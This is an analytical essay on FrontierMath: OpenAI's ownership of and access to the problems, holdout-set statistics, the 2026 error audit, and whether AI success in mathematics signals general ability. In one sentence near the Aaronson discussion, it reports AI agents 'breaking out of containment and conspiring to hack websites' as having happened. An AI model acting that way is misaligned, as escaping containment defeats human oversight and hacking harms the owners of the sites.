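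Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, confirmed on Reddit that OpenAI had itself tested o3 on the dataset and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate. The economist Paul Romer quoted Glazer's comment in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and wrote of the "collapse of Frontier Math".

Epoch AI then clarified the ownership and access terms and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

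### What OpenAI owns and can see

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned, including those whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI also commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact numbers for the private problems, as they stood before the 2026 revision:

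| | Private problems | Problem statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI keeps the solutions to a holdout set of problems from OpenAI. It uses this set to check whether OpenAI's models do worse when the company doesn't have the answers.

OpenAI also has the holdout questions for Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them, or run a model on each one many times and keep the most common answer. Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the solutions of 20 Tier 4 problems, which makes that holdout set much safer.

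The holdout set was not finished when OpenAI announced o3's first score of 25.2%, so nobody could have checked that score against problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. In January 2025, Besiroglu wrote about the set as if it already existed, but Glazer said that Epoch AI was still developing it, and the clarification said that Epoch AI was "finalizing" 50 problems.

### Whether the access raised OpenAI's scores

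Epoch AI has admitted that it should have disclosed more. A separate question is whether OpenAI gained an unfair advantage, either by training on the problems or by using them to guide its research.

There is no known evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The promise not to do so was only verbal, and some forum users wanted it in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders could hardly check it and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing.

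The holdout set offers some evidence. Epoch AI has published how three OpenAI models did on problems with and without OpenAI access:

| Model | Part of the test | OpenAI has the solutions | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
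| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

All three OpenAI models scored lower on the Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others. We would expect the opposite if OpenAI had trained on those solutions. After the GPT-5.2 Pro result, Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, however, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Epoch AI says neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap is statistically significant.

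The Tier 4 results are reassuring, but they don't rule out a smaller advantage. Since three models in a row did better on the holdout set, those 20 problems may be easier or contain fewer errors, which could hide some benefit from OpenAI's access. Running models from Anthropic or Google on both groups of problems would be a better check. If they show the same gap as OpenAI's models, OpenAI's access probably made no difference.

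Small numbers are the other limitation. The standard error of a score, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of problems the model can solve and n is the number of problems. For a model at 25% on a holdout set of 50 problems, this is √(0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 points. By luck alone, the model could easily score 19% or 31%.

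The score on the other 240 problems also varies, by about 3 points. Combining the two gives a standard error of nearly 7 points for the gap between the scores. A gap usually counts as statistically significant at about twice its standard error, which is about 13 points here. If access raised a model's score on the problems OpenAI could see from 25% to 33%, Epoch AI probably couldn't tell, but it could probably detect an increase from 10% to 25%.

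The same calculation for GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3 gives a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 7 or 8. This is compatible with both no inflation and an inflation of 20 points.

The second possible advantage is that OpenAI can use the problems as often as it likes to compare training methods or early versions of a model, and then keep whatever scores best. Other companies have to wait for Epoch AI to test their models. The verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but his statement doesn't cover later models.

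Choosing models by their score could inflate the reported score through luck. Suppose OpenAI tests ten equally good versions of a model on 240 problems, and each version can solve 25% of problems like these. Their scores will differ by chance, and the best will be about 4 percentage points too high on average. In practice the effect would be smaller, because similar versions tend to solve the same problems. Inflation of this size is far too small for the holdout set to detect.

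The other effect is that OpenAI finds methods that really are better at hard mathematics. Its models then also improve on the holdout set, and the scores accurately reflect their ability. OpenAI would still have an unfair advantage over competitors, and one of the main worries of the critics on LessWrong was that this could speed up AI development.

### The errors found in 2026

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the changes were:

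| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

That makes 147 problems out of 350, or 42%.

A small error can make a problem useless as a test. One of the public sample problems was misstated. Several models correctly answered the question as written, 281718171540, but the grader marked them wrong because its answer key was for the intended question. In January 2026, Epoch AI also found two faulty Tier 4 problems. The grader was at fault in one of them, and five OpenAI models gained a point when Epoch AI regraded their old answers.

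Errors like these mostly lower scores. Epoch AI found that all scores were higher on the new version and that the ranking of the models stayed similar.

GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score more than doubled, from 35% to 73%. In April 2026 OpenAI had reported 35.4%, which is 17 of the 48 private problems. Two of the 43 problems in the new version are public, so 41 are private, and 73% of those is 30. We can work out how much of the rise the revision could have caused:

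1. Epoch AI removed seven private problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven, its 17 correct answers would now count out of 41, which is 41%.
2. Epoch AI also corrected 12 problems. If the model got no credit for any of them before and solved all of them afterwards, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%.
3. The actual score was 30, so at least one of the extra correct answers came from a problem that Epoch AI had not changed.

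The revision can therefore explain at most 35 of the 38 points, and only if GPT-5.5 solved all 12 corrected problems, which isn't very likely. If it solved them at the same rate as the rest, it got about nine right. The total would then be 26 of 41, or 63%, and the revision would explain 28 points. The remaining four problems would be ones that GPT-5.5 had failed in April and solved in June.

Differences between runs could account for those four. Epoch AI's pages list the same token limits, prompt and tools for both versions, so there is no sign that Epoch AI made the test more generous in June. However, OpenAI says it ran its April tests in a research environment at the "xhigh" effort setting. Luck or a different setting or scaffold may have contributed. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten times on the old Tier 4, the model solved 38% of the problems at least once, compared with the 27% OpenAI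 reported.

So most of the jump came from correcting the test, and GPT-5.5 was better at Tier 4 mathematics in April than its score indicated. If the 17 problems it answered correctly were all free of errors, it had already solved 59% of the 29 sound private problems.

The errors distort the history of scores on Tiers 1–3 in the same way. Only 172 of the original 300 problems, or 57%, had no error. Models had collectively solved 57% of the problems by October 2025, though the match may be a coincidence. Epoch AI guessed at the time that even many more runs would not get those models past 70%. Much of that apparent limit may have come from errors in the test rather than from the models' abilities.

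Models must still have received credit for good answers on some of the flawed problems. If they had received none, GPT-5.5's 52% on the old version would become about 90% on the sound problems, more than the 87% with which Claude Fable 5 led the new ranking. On the same assumption, GPT-5's 25% would become 44%, so its score on a sound test would probably have been between those two figures. The rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 was therefore likely smaller than the 62 points in the table, but at least 40.

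The revision also provides an unplanned test for cheating. A model that had memorised the stored answers would have reproduced the wrong ones too, and lost those points when Epoch AI corrected them. If OpenAI's models had done this on a large scale, they should have dropped in the ranking, but the ranking hardly changed. This test only works for problems where Epoch AI changed the answer, not where it fixed the question. A count of how often each company's models had given the old wrong answers would be stronger evidence.

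### Which scores to rely on

Claude Fable 5's scores of 87% and 88% are the most trustworthy of the high scores, because Epoch AI ran the tests itself on the corrected problems and Anthropic, which made the model, has no access to the solutions. OpenAI's access can't explain these scores or the result from Google, which doesn't have access either. Google's AI co-mathematician got 23 of 48 on the old Tier 4, more than any OpenAI model in the table had managed on that version.

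Companies could still learn some of the problems, because Epoch AI usually tests a model by sending them to the developer's own servers. For this reason, it ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another provider. But the problems don't come with solutions, and there is no sign that Anthropic or Google collected them.

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems. Unless the access rules have changed, OpenAI can see only some of these problems, so Epoch AI must have been involved in the test. Even if the model had an unfair advantage on every problem OpenAI could see, it missed at most one of the holdout problems, so it is hard to argue that access produced the result.

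Scores from before June 2026 are still useful for comparing models that Epoch AI tested under similar settings, but they understate the models' ability. o3's 25.2% is the least useful number in the table because OpenAI ran the test itself with an undisclosed amount of computing power, had the solutions, and later released a model that scored far lower.

FrontierMath can measure little further progress by the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra has solved all but one of the 41 Tier 4 problems, only four more than Claude Fable 5. Tests made of unsolved problems, such as FrontierMath Erdős, leave more room for progress and have no stored solutions that a sponsor could see.

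## The case that mathematics shows general ability growing

OpenAI's team already had AGI in mind when it took on the Olympiad. Sheryl Hsu, one of its three members, told Scientific American that everything they did for the project also had to be useful for building AGI. The general-ability reading began with statements like this from the labs, and people outside them have since taken it further. It has three premises:

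1. The 2025 systems were language models trained with general methods, unlike the specialised theorem provers of 2024.
2. They could reason correctly for hours, while earlier models managed seconds or minutes.
3. Mathematics comes first because progress there is easy to measure and reward, so other fields should follow after a delay.

Alexander Wei and Noam Brown, the other two members of the team, argued for the first two premises in July 2025 and hoped for something like the third. Luong and Lockhart also stressed the contrast with 2024. They expected agents that combine fluent language with rigorous reasoning to help scientists and engineers "on the path to AGI". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more explicit about the third premise. The introduction to *Grant Sanderson*, a June 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, presents mathematics as a concrete preview of AI progress in other fields.

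Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, describes the trend behind this view:

- 2023: models can't reliably add four-digit numbers.
- 2024: they solve hardly any problems in a high-school contest.
- 2025: they win gold at the IMO.
- Early 2026: they solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried.
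- September 2026: OpenAI's agents solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in 88 hours.

The trend is real, but its entries don't all measure the same thing. The 2024 entry describes ordinary chat models and leaves out Google DeepMind's silver-medal provers, while the last entry comes from about 10,000 agents working together on one problem. So part of the rise comes from using far more computing power on each problem.

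### How general the systems were

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the whole team, Brown said his earlier projects on AI for poker and the board game Diplomacy took years. The last push for the IMO took three people about two months. Brown said AI now moves too fast to justify building a system that can do only one task, and the team avoided the proof assistant Lean for the same reason. Wei thought informal reasoning can deal with much more of the world than anyone can formalise.

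"General-purpose" can describe a training method that also works in fields such as law or biology, given suitable data and rewards, or a single model that can write proofs, code and letters. OpenAI claimed both kinds of generality. Neither implies transfer, where training a model on mathematics also makes it better at other subjects, such as law.

In July 2025 outsiders couldn't check either claim, because neither lab had released its model. The first evidence came within weeks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI used the IMO model, unmodified, as the strongest member of a group of models at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system placed sixth against 330 human contestants. A year earlier, OpenAI had placed in the 49th percentile with a model tuned for the contest.

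In September, at the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, Google DeepMind's solved ten, and the best human team solved eleven, according to Willison (2025). OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the contest. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's result as building directly on its IMO work.

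OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already public, solved eleven of the twelve problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one. Hsu told Scientific American that GPT-5 did not contain the methods from the IMO project. Most of the result therefore shows that OpenAI's models already had broad abilities, and tells us little about whether the new methods worked outside mathematics.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Three models that were already public, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, reached gold level on the 2025 problems using a pipeline that had each model check and improve its own proofs. The paper calls this pipeline essential. The models had the necessary mathematical ability but couldn't reliably turn it into complete proofs by themselves.

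Programming contests are close to mathematics, since a computer can test the submitted code. The written parts of science Olympiads are a somewhat broader test. Wei had predicted that the IMO model would probably be good at the written part of the Physics Olympiad but would need robotics for the experiments. In February 2026 Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported gold-level results on the written sections of the 2025 physics and chemistry Olympiads. It also reported 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. These scores came from a newer version of Deep Think, so they support the general trend more than they support Google DeepMind's claims about the 2025 model.

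Google DeepMind's 2025 system was also the less general of the two because it had extra preparation for the IMO. Google later paid for an outside evaluation of the public version. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* found it better at using background knowledge and doing precise computations, but limited in creativity and sometimes unreliable with citations.

By July 2026 the first premise no longer depended on the labs' claims. Ordinary released models got full or nearly full marks on the new IMO problems, and people used the same models for programming and office work. These models had still been trained on a lot of mathematics. Brown said in 2025 that the high-quality mathematical data his team had collected would also go into future models.

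### From seconds to hours

In announcing OpenAI's result, Wei ordered four mathematics tests by how long a problem takes a very good human:

| Test | Problems | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | About 0.1 minutes |
| MATH | Contest problems with short answers | About 1 minute |
| AIME | Harder US contest problems with whole-number answers | About 10 minutes |
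| IMO | Proof problems | About 100 minutes |

Each step is ten times longer than the one before, so the whole sequence covers a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Wei told Sequoia Capital that developers had still used GSM8K as a standard test about two years earlier, which works out to one doubling every two and a half months.

Wei expected this to matter outside mathematics too. He told Scientific American that ChatGPT was at first good for quick questions and was improving at longer tasks. Even the longest IMO proofs contained no mistakes, at a time when many leading models could not write a coherent five-page report.

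A research result takes perhaps 1,500 hours by Wei's estimate, another factor of 1,000. At the same pace, models would have reached that level around mid-2027. Wei did not predict this; he called the gap between contests and research "very intimidating" and said the Millennium problems were "still very far away". Little more than a year later, OpenAI's agents solved one of them. This counts in favour of the general-ability reading, because even the people who built the gold-medal model had underestimated what would follow.

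But human solving time is a rough measure. It combines the length of a task with its difficulty, and models can improve at one without improving as much at the other. Wei thought the IMO model was better at problems that need many small steps than at hard combinatorics problems, which often need an unexpected insight. Problem 6 was one of these, and Hsu said the model made no progress on it even when the team used a lot of computing power.

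The solution of the Millennium problem is also hard to place on Wei's scale. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown says that models do better on "basically any reasoning benchmark" the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Developers therefore run many agents in parallel, which is less efficient because no single agent has the whole context. In this case the agents used 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. Patel compares the total to one person thinking full-time for about 4,000 years.

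No agent could have worked on the problem for more than 88 hours, which is about 20 times as long as one IMO session, not 1,000 times. The result shows that thousands of agents can share the work on a mathematics problem. It is weaker evidence that a single agent can stay on task for months, as many jobs require. Work is probably also easier to share in mathematics than in most fields, because agents can check each other's partial results.

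### Why other fields might follow

Wei told Scientific American that mathematics is a good testing ground because people can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, but disagree more about a poem. He hoped that methods developed on hard mathematics would work elsewhere. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI (2026) argued in its announcement that keeping a complicated argument coherent and connecting distant ideas are also useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine.

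The best argument for expecting other fields to follow is that earlier AI advances spread beyond their first uses. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and that it then turned out to work for generating text and images. Likewise, reasoning models first worked on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many other fields.

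These precedents show that methods can spread, but not how fast or how far. That depends partly on why mathematics is ahead. If it seems ahead mainly because its progress is easiest to measure, other fields may be improving just as fast without our noticing. If it is ahead because correct answers are easy to reward, progress in other fields has to wait until somebody finds a good way to reward work in them, which could take a year or several decades.

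The medal can't tell us which explanation is right, because it is a result in mathematics and the third premise is a prediction about other fields. We can put this in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the general-ability reading is true / chance of the result if the special-case reading is true).

If a gold medal was equally likely on both readings, the medal should not change anyone's mind about which is right. But how OpenAI won it might. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model had a 40% chance of winning gold with hard-to-check prose proofs on the general-ability reading and a 20% chance on the special-case reading. Someone who started out thinking the two readings equally likely should then raise their confidence in the general-ability reading from 50% to 67%, which is a real change but not a decisive one.

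Evidence from other fields is more direct, and so far it is mixed. In November 2026 Patel still called GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium problems but can't do the job of his video editor. He added that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3. Both remarks fit a prediction that other fields will eventually catch up with mathematics, but that prediction is hard to disprove because it doesn't say how long they will take.

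In his conversation with Patel, Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, offers a more specific test, based on how AI might solve a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. It might connect two existing fields, which would draw on the models' unusual breadth of knowledge. Sanderson thinks this has little to do with what most office work requires. But if AI had to build a new theory first, he would be surprised if that ability had no effect outside mathematics. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture looks like the first kind of solution, since it applied known ideas from algebraic number theory to a question in geometry.

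### How much the holders conclude

A modest version of the general-ability reading is that models' reasoning is improving across many kinds of tasks. Wei, Hsu, Luong and Lockhart made roughly this claim in 2025. When Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Wei said the team had wanted to improve reinforcement learning in general and was excited to use the techniques in other domains, but he did not say yes. Brown was somewhat bolder. He agreed that models still struggled to come up with good questions, but saw no fundamental barrier to their doing so.

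The modest version of this case has held up well, at least for written problems with clear answers. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) reported that Deep Think had moved on to professional research problems in mathematics, physics and computer science, though experts directed it.

The strong version of this case is that AGI is near. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He links the mathematics results to this forecast by claiming that AI will soon automate AI research, which he thinks resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at. Without that claim, his description of GPT-6 as narrow would count against such a short timeline.

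Patel also responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities. This is a good reply to anyone who thought hard problems would require them, but it doesn't show that AI can do work that consists largely of finding the right question.

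The computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes close to the strong version without giving a date. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved major mathematical problems. He thinks people who said so should now change their minds rather than choose a new sign to wait for.

The complaint about moving the goalposts is fair, but a sign chosen in advance can still be misleading. Around 2023, Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win IMO gold wouldn't be AGI. Sanderson expected IMO gold to be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right. But Aaronson's case rests on more than mathematics. His old list of warning signs also included AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and he counts those as having happened too.

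## The case that mathematics is an unusually easy domain to train on

On the special-case reading, reinforcement learning works best where developers can give a model a clear task, let it try repeatedly, and score every attempt, which is possible in mathematics but not in most jobs. This reading roughly predicts a model that can solve a Millennium problem but can't replace a video editor. If it is right, a gold medal is good evidence that the training works in mathematics, but weak evidence about how soon it will work elsewhere.

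### Five features that make training easy

The table compares solving an ordinary mathematics problem with running a laboratory project to test whether a drug slows tumours in mice, and with editing ten hours of interviews into a one-hour video.

| Feature | Mathematics problem | Laboratory project | Video edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problem statement | Fits in a paragraph and leaves nothing open | Clear aim, but the scientist chooses the dose, controls and measurements | "Make it interesting" |
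| All information supplied | The statement and published mathematics are enough | Some of it is known only to the technicians, or to nobody yet | The editor has to know the host's taste and the audience |
| No delay or cost in testing | Seconds, almost free | Months, and thousands of dollars | Cheap to produce, but somebody has to watch it |
| Definite verdict | Right or wrong | Noisy, so a good drug can fail by chance | Viewers disagree |
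| Abundant problems | Huge numbers of exercises, and programs can generate more | Few projects, and many failures go unpublished | Plenty of footage, but few records of why editors made each cut |

The two tasks are hard to train on for different reasons. A model can cut the same footage a thousand times at little cost, but the results are hard to score. The drug project has a measurable result, but it comes slowly. Suppose one run of the experiment takes three months and costs $20,000. A group of eight attempts, as in the earlier training example, would cost $160,000 and produce one small update to the model, and training takes a great many updates.

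Patel thinks people overlook how important it is for a task to be easy to repeat. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Grant Sanderson, he calls this "grindability" and uses it to explain why AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary websites. A developer can easily check whether a model has booked an event or ordered a parcel, but can't run a thousand checkouts on Amazon at once because the site blocks bots. Building a copy of every website takes a lot of work.

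A developer can copy a coding project into hundreds of identical containers and have the model attempt the same change in each. Because every attempt starts from the same point, if one succeeds and another fails, the cause must be something the model did. But if the task is to start a business or trade shares for a day, the world has changed before the next attempt. Patel calls this a naive theory from someone outside the labs, but it fits the training method described earlier, which compares attempts at the same problem.

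Sanderson adds that mathematics can proceed with almost no human involvement. A developer could leave a model to extend a copy of Mathlib, the library of formal proofs, for ten years. The model could invent its own conjectures and definitions, and Lean would check every proof. Sanderson thinks no other field has anything like this. Someone would still have to determine which results were useful.

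### Doubts about the medal

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the 2025 medals "awfully impressive" but drew few conclusions from them. They pointed out that neither lab had explained why its system did so much better than earlier models, none of which had reached even bronze in an outside test. Without an explanation, they saw little reason to assume that the methods would work on other kinds of problems. They also found the style of OpenAI's proofs suspicious. The proofs repeatedly included reassurances that the model was on the right track, and one answered a geometry problem with more than 300 lines of algebra. They thought this suggested that the model was not a standard language model, and so might not be as broadly capable as one.

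This request for evidence was reasonable, but OpenAI's success with the same model in a programming contest only partly met it, because contest programming shares nearly all the features in the table.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis called this "pure fantasy" and said AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance by itself, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. That claim has held up badly, because OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points ten months after they made it.

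In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls this "truly, genuinely amazing" but now objects that Alpöge guided the work for months, which would have been unnecessary if AGI had arrived. That objection is fair for this proof but harder to make about the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem that OpenAI's agents solved.

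Sanderson has doubts about the medal because contestants can train for much of the IMO, although the problem setters try to prevent this. AI could train for it too, and some topics were easier for it than others. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, largely by brute force, but failed on both combinatorics problems. Sanderson thinks it would have won gold if that year's exam had contained more geometry. If so, the step from silver to gold partly reflected the choice of topics.

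### Uneven ability within mathematics

If ease of training explains why mathematics is ahead of other fields, it should also explain differences within mathematics. In the Epoch AI interview, Daniel Litt said he found models better than himself at proving inequalities but weak in algebraic geometry and number theory. A model can write code to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but for many questions in algebraic geometry no useful code exists. Litt also guessed that there is more training data for inequalities and that new examples of them are easier to generate.

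He also noticed that the models made a real attempt to solve combinatorics questions, but in algebraic geometry they mostly looked for the result in the literature and added one or two steps. A graduate student with the same knowledge could have done much more with it.

Memorisation affects how we should read FrontierMath scores. A person who needs an intermediate result often has to work out that it might exist and then prove it. A model that has memorised the literature can recall it, so the question mostly tests the model's knowledge rather than the reasoning a person would need.

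Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had some evidence for this. Each FrontierMath problem is rated for the background knowledge, execution (roughly, the amount of careful calculation) and creativity it requires. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with high ratings for background or execution, but its results did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. The models may have recalled the steps that looked creative to the raters.

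Some of this unevenness soon shrank. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture used algebraic number theory, close to an area where Litt had found models weak. Litt had also predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem by itself within ten years, but OpenAI's agents solved one in less than a year. By February 2026 he already expected to lose a bet against AI writing top-level papers, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). But Andreessen Horowitz's summary of a September 2026 interview reports that he still sees models struggle with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions.

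Litt only partly accepts the special-case reading. In the Epoch AI interview, he said that the main obstacle to automating mathematical research, as with any other job, was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. Once they could do this in software, he expected good mathematical research to follow. On this view, contest problems are unusual because they are short and well defined, but mathematics as a whole is not unusual.

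### Ord's argument about questions

In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Toby Ord makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on how hard a problem AI can solve. He describes mathematics as several kinds of work, some of which machines already do. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, until calculators and computers took it over in the twentieth century. Over the last 40 years, programs such as Mathematica have automated most symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations and finding integrals. Proof is now being automated too. Ord places asking the right questions and opening up new fields above proof.

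Ord's argument that questions are important starts from the number of possible statements, which grows exponentially with their length. The statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even if a machine could prove any true statement in a microsecond, going through the statements one by one, it would not reach the Erdős problem about distances before the stars burn out.

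A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose a line has 60 characters and each can be one of 50 symbols:

1. There are 50⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁰², possible lines.
2. Nearly all of them are gibberish. If only one in 10²⁰ is a meaningful statement, 10⁸² are left, still more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe.
3. The last stars will burn out in about 10¹⁴ years, or 3 × 10²¹ seconds. At a million statements per second, the machine would get through about 3 × 10²⁷ of them by then.
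4. This is less than one in 10⁵⁴ of the meaningful statements.

A second machine that could instantly rate each statement's interest would not solve the problem, because it too would have to process every statement. A mathematician has to find the important questions while generating at most a tiny fraction of the unimportant ones, which people can evidently do. Ord compares this task to science, where experiments eliminate wrong hypotheses but somebody first has to think of one worth testing.

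He then estimates how much of a result is already in the question. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If you add the answer to a yes/no question, you get the finished statement, so

information in the question = information in the statement − 1 bit.

If a conjecture takes 300 bits to write down, the question already contains 299 of them, and learning whether the conjecture is true adds one. The answer adds less when one outcome is more likely, only about 0.47 bits on average if mathematicians are 90% sure that the conjecture is true. When the question asks for an object, such as a number with certain properties, the answer adds as many bits as it takes to specify that object. If the number takes 40 bits, the question contains the other 260. Ord concludes that finding the right question can be half the work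 or more.

The estimate usefully corrects the idea that questions take no work to pose, but information is a poor measure of work. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis fits in a sentence, and it took 167 years to find out that the answer was yes. The result also depends on what counts as the answer. Ord's rule for objects also covers proofs, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 250,000 pages when first released, so by that count the question contains almost none of the information.

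His point about training doesn't rely on this estimate. No good benchmark exists for finding questions, so developers have neither good training data nor a verifiable reward for it. Models might have picked up the skill as a by-product of reading mathematics or learning to prove things, but it is hard to see how else they would have learned it. Patel similarly says in the podcast that a benchmark and a training environment are basically the same thing.

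Mathematical papers may not help much either. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the former research mathematician David Bessis gives an example. One of his best theorems was easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist, and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He later used one of these definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and his reputation came from that result. Litt also says that a written proof conveys little of the understanding behind it. Training on papers gives a model many finished arguments but few records of how people chose the concepts.

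### Concepts that took a century to prove useful

Ord thinks the most important work in mathematics has been the discovery of new fields. Before the seventeenth century nobody could properly state a question about probabilities, though nothing had prevented the ancients from inventing probability theory. In the nineteenth century mathematicians extended geometry to higher dimensions, curved spaces and fractals. Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, so the need for better proof techniques doesn't explain why they took another two thousand years to appear.

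Could a developer reward a model for inventing such a field? Patel and Sanderson discuss this through group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, whose value took about a century to become clear:

- Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange looked for a formula for equations containing x⁵, like the one students learn for x². He didn't find one, but had the idea of studying how expressions change when you swap their variables.
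- In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists.
- Évariste Galois, still a teenager, saw that the symmetries themselves were the real subject. The academy in Paris rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow, and he died in a duel in 1832.
- Joseph Liouville published the papers in the 1840s, and Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory by 1870.
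- In the twentieth century Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

A reward of 1 for solving the general quintic equation and 0 for failing would have given Lagrange nothing and Galois little more, since Abel had already settled the main question. Expert judges would not have fixed this, because the experts of the time rejected Galois's work. Training on the eventual usefulness of group theory would have meant waiting a hundred years for one reward.

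Patel gives a smaller example from ordinary work. Andy Matuschak and a collaborator tried to get language models to write good flashcards, using a long prompt on the best available model and reinforcement learning on open models, but had little success. Patel thinks this is because the writer of a flashcard has to imagine what the reader will be thinking in three months.

The group theory example is extreme, however. Sanderson notes that people recognised general relativity as a good theory right away. Galois did not need to know about quarks to sense that his ideas were promising, so people must be using some earlier signal. Sanderson suggests that part of this signal is how much a small set of concepts can explain, which a developer might be able to measure, though he doesn't think it would be easy. Patel expects AI to learn to recognise good theories early at some point, since people have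 somehow managed it.

### How far the argument goes

Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether today's models can find good questions, and that AI may learn to do so "very swiftly". He concludes only that automating proof would not by itself be the end of mathematics. Because no benchmark measures the skill of finding good questions, it could emerge without any headline score. Sanderson expects to notice it when mathematicians say that a conversation with a model helped them decide what to work on.

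Sanderson has become less confident about what AI will leave for people to do. He used to think mathematicians would turn to explaining AI's proofs, but by June 2026 he suspected that AI would explain them better than most people could. In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog that September, he proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling explanations, much as mathematicians have long done for proofs.

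Patel accepts that progress has been fastest in the easily checked parts of mathematics, such as finding counterexamples. But he replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without the skills Ord describes. This shows that the trainable part of mathematics is larger than most people thought, and the same could be true of other fields. It doesn't refute Ord, though, because he never said that famous problems were out of reach.

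Mathematics may also be ahead because AI companies spend more on it. Patel says that they are spending billions on it for publicity, and that a solved problem makes a better headline than a well-edited video. If money explains much of the lead, other fields could catch up once companies spend as much on them, though the features in the table would still affect how much progress each dollar buys.

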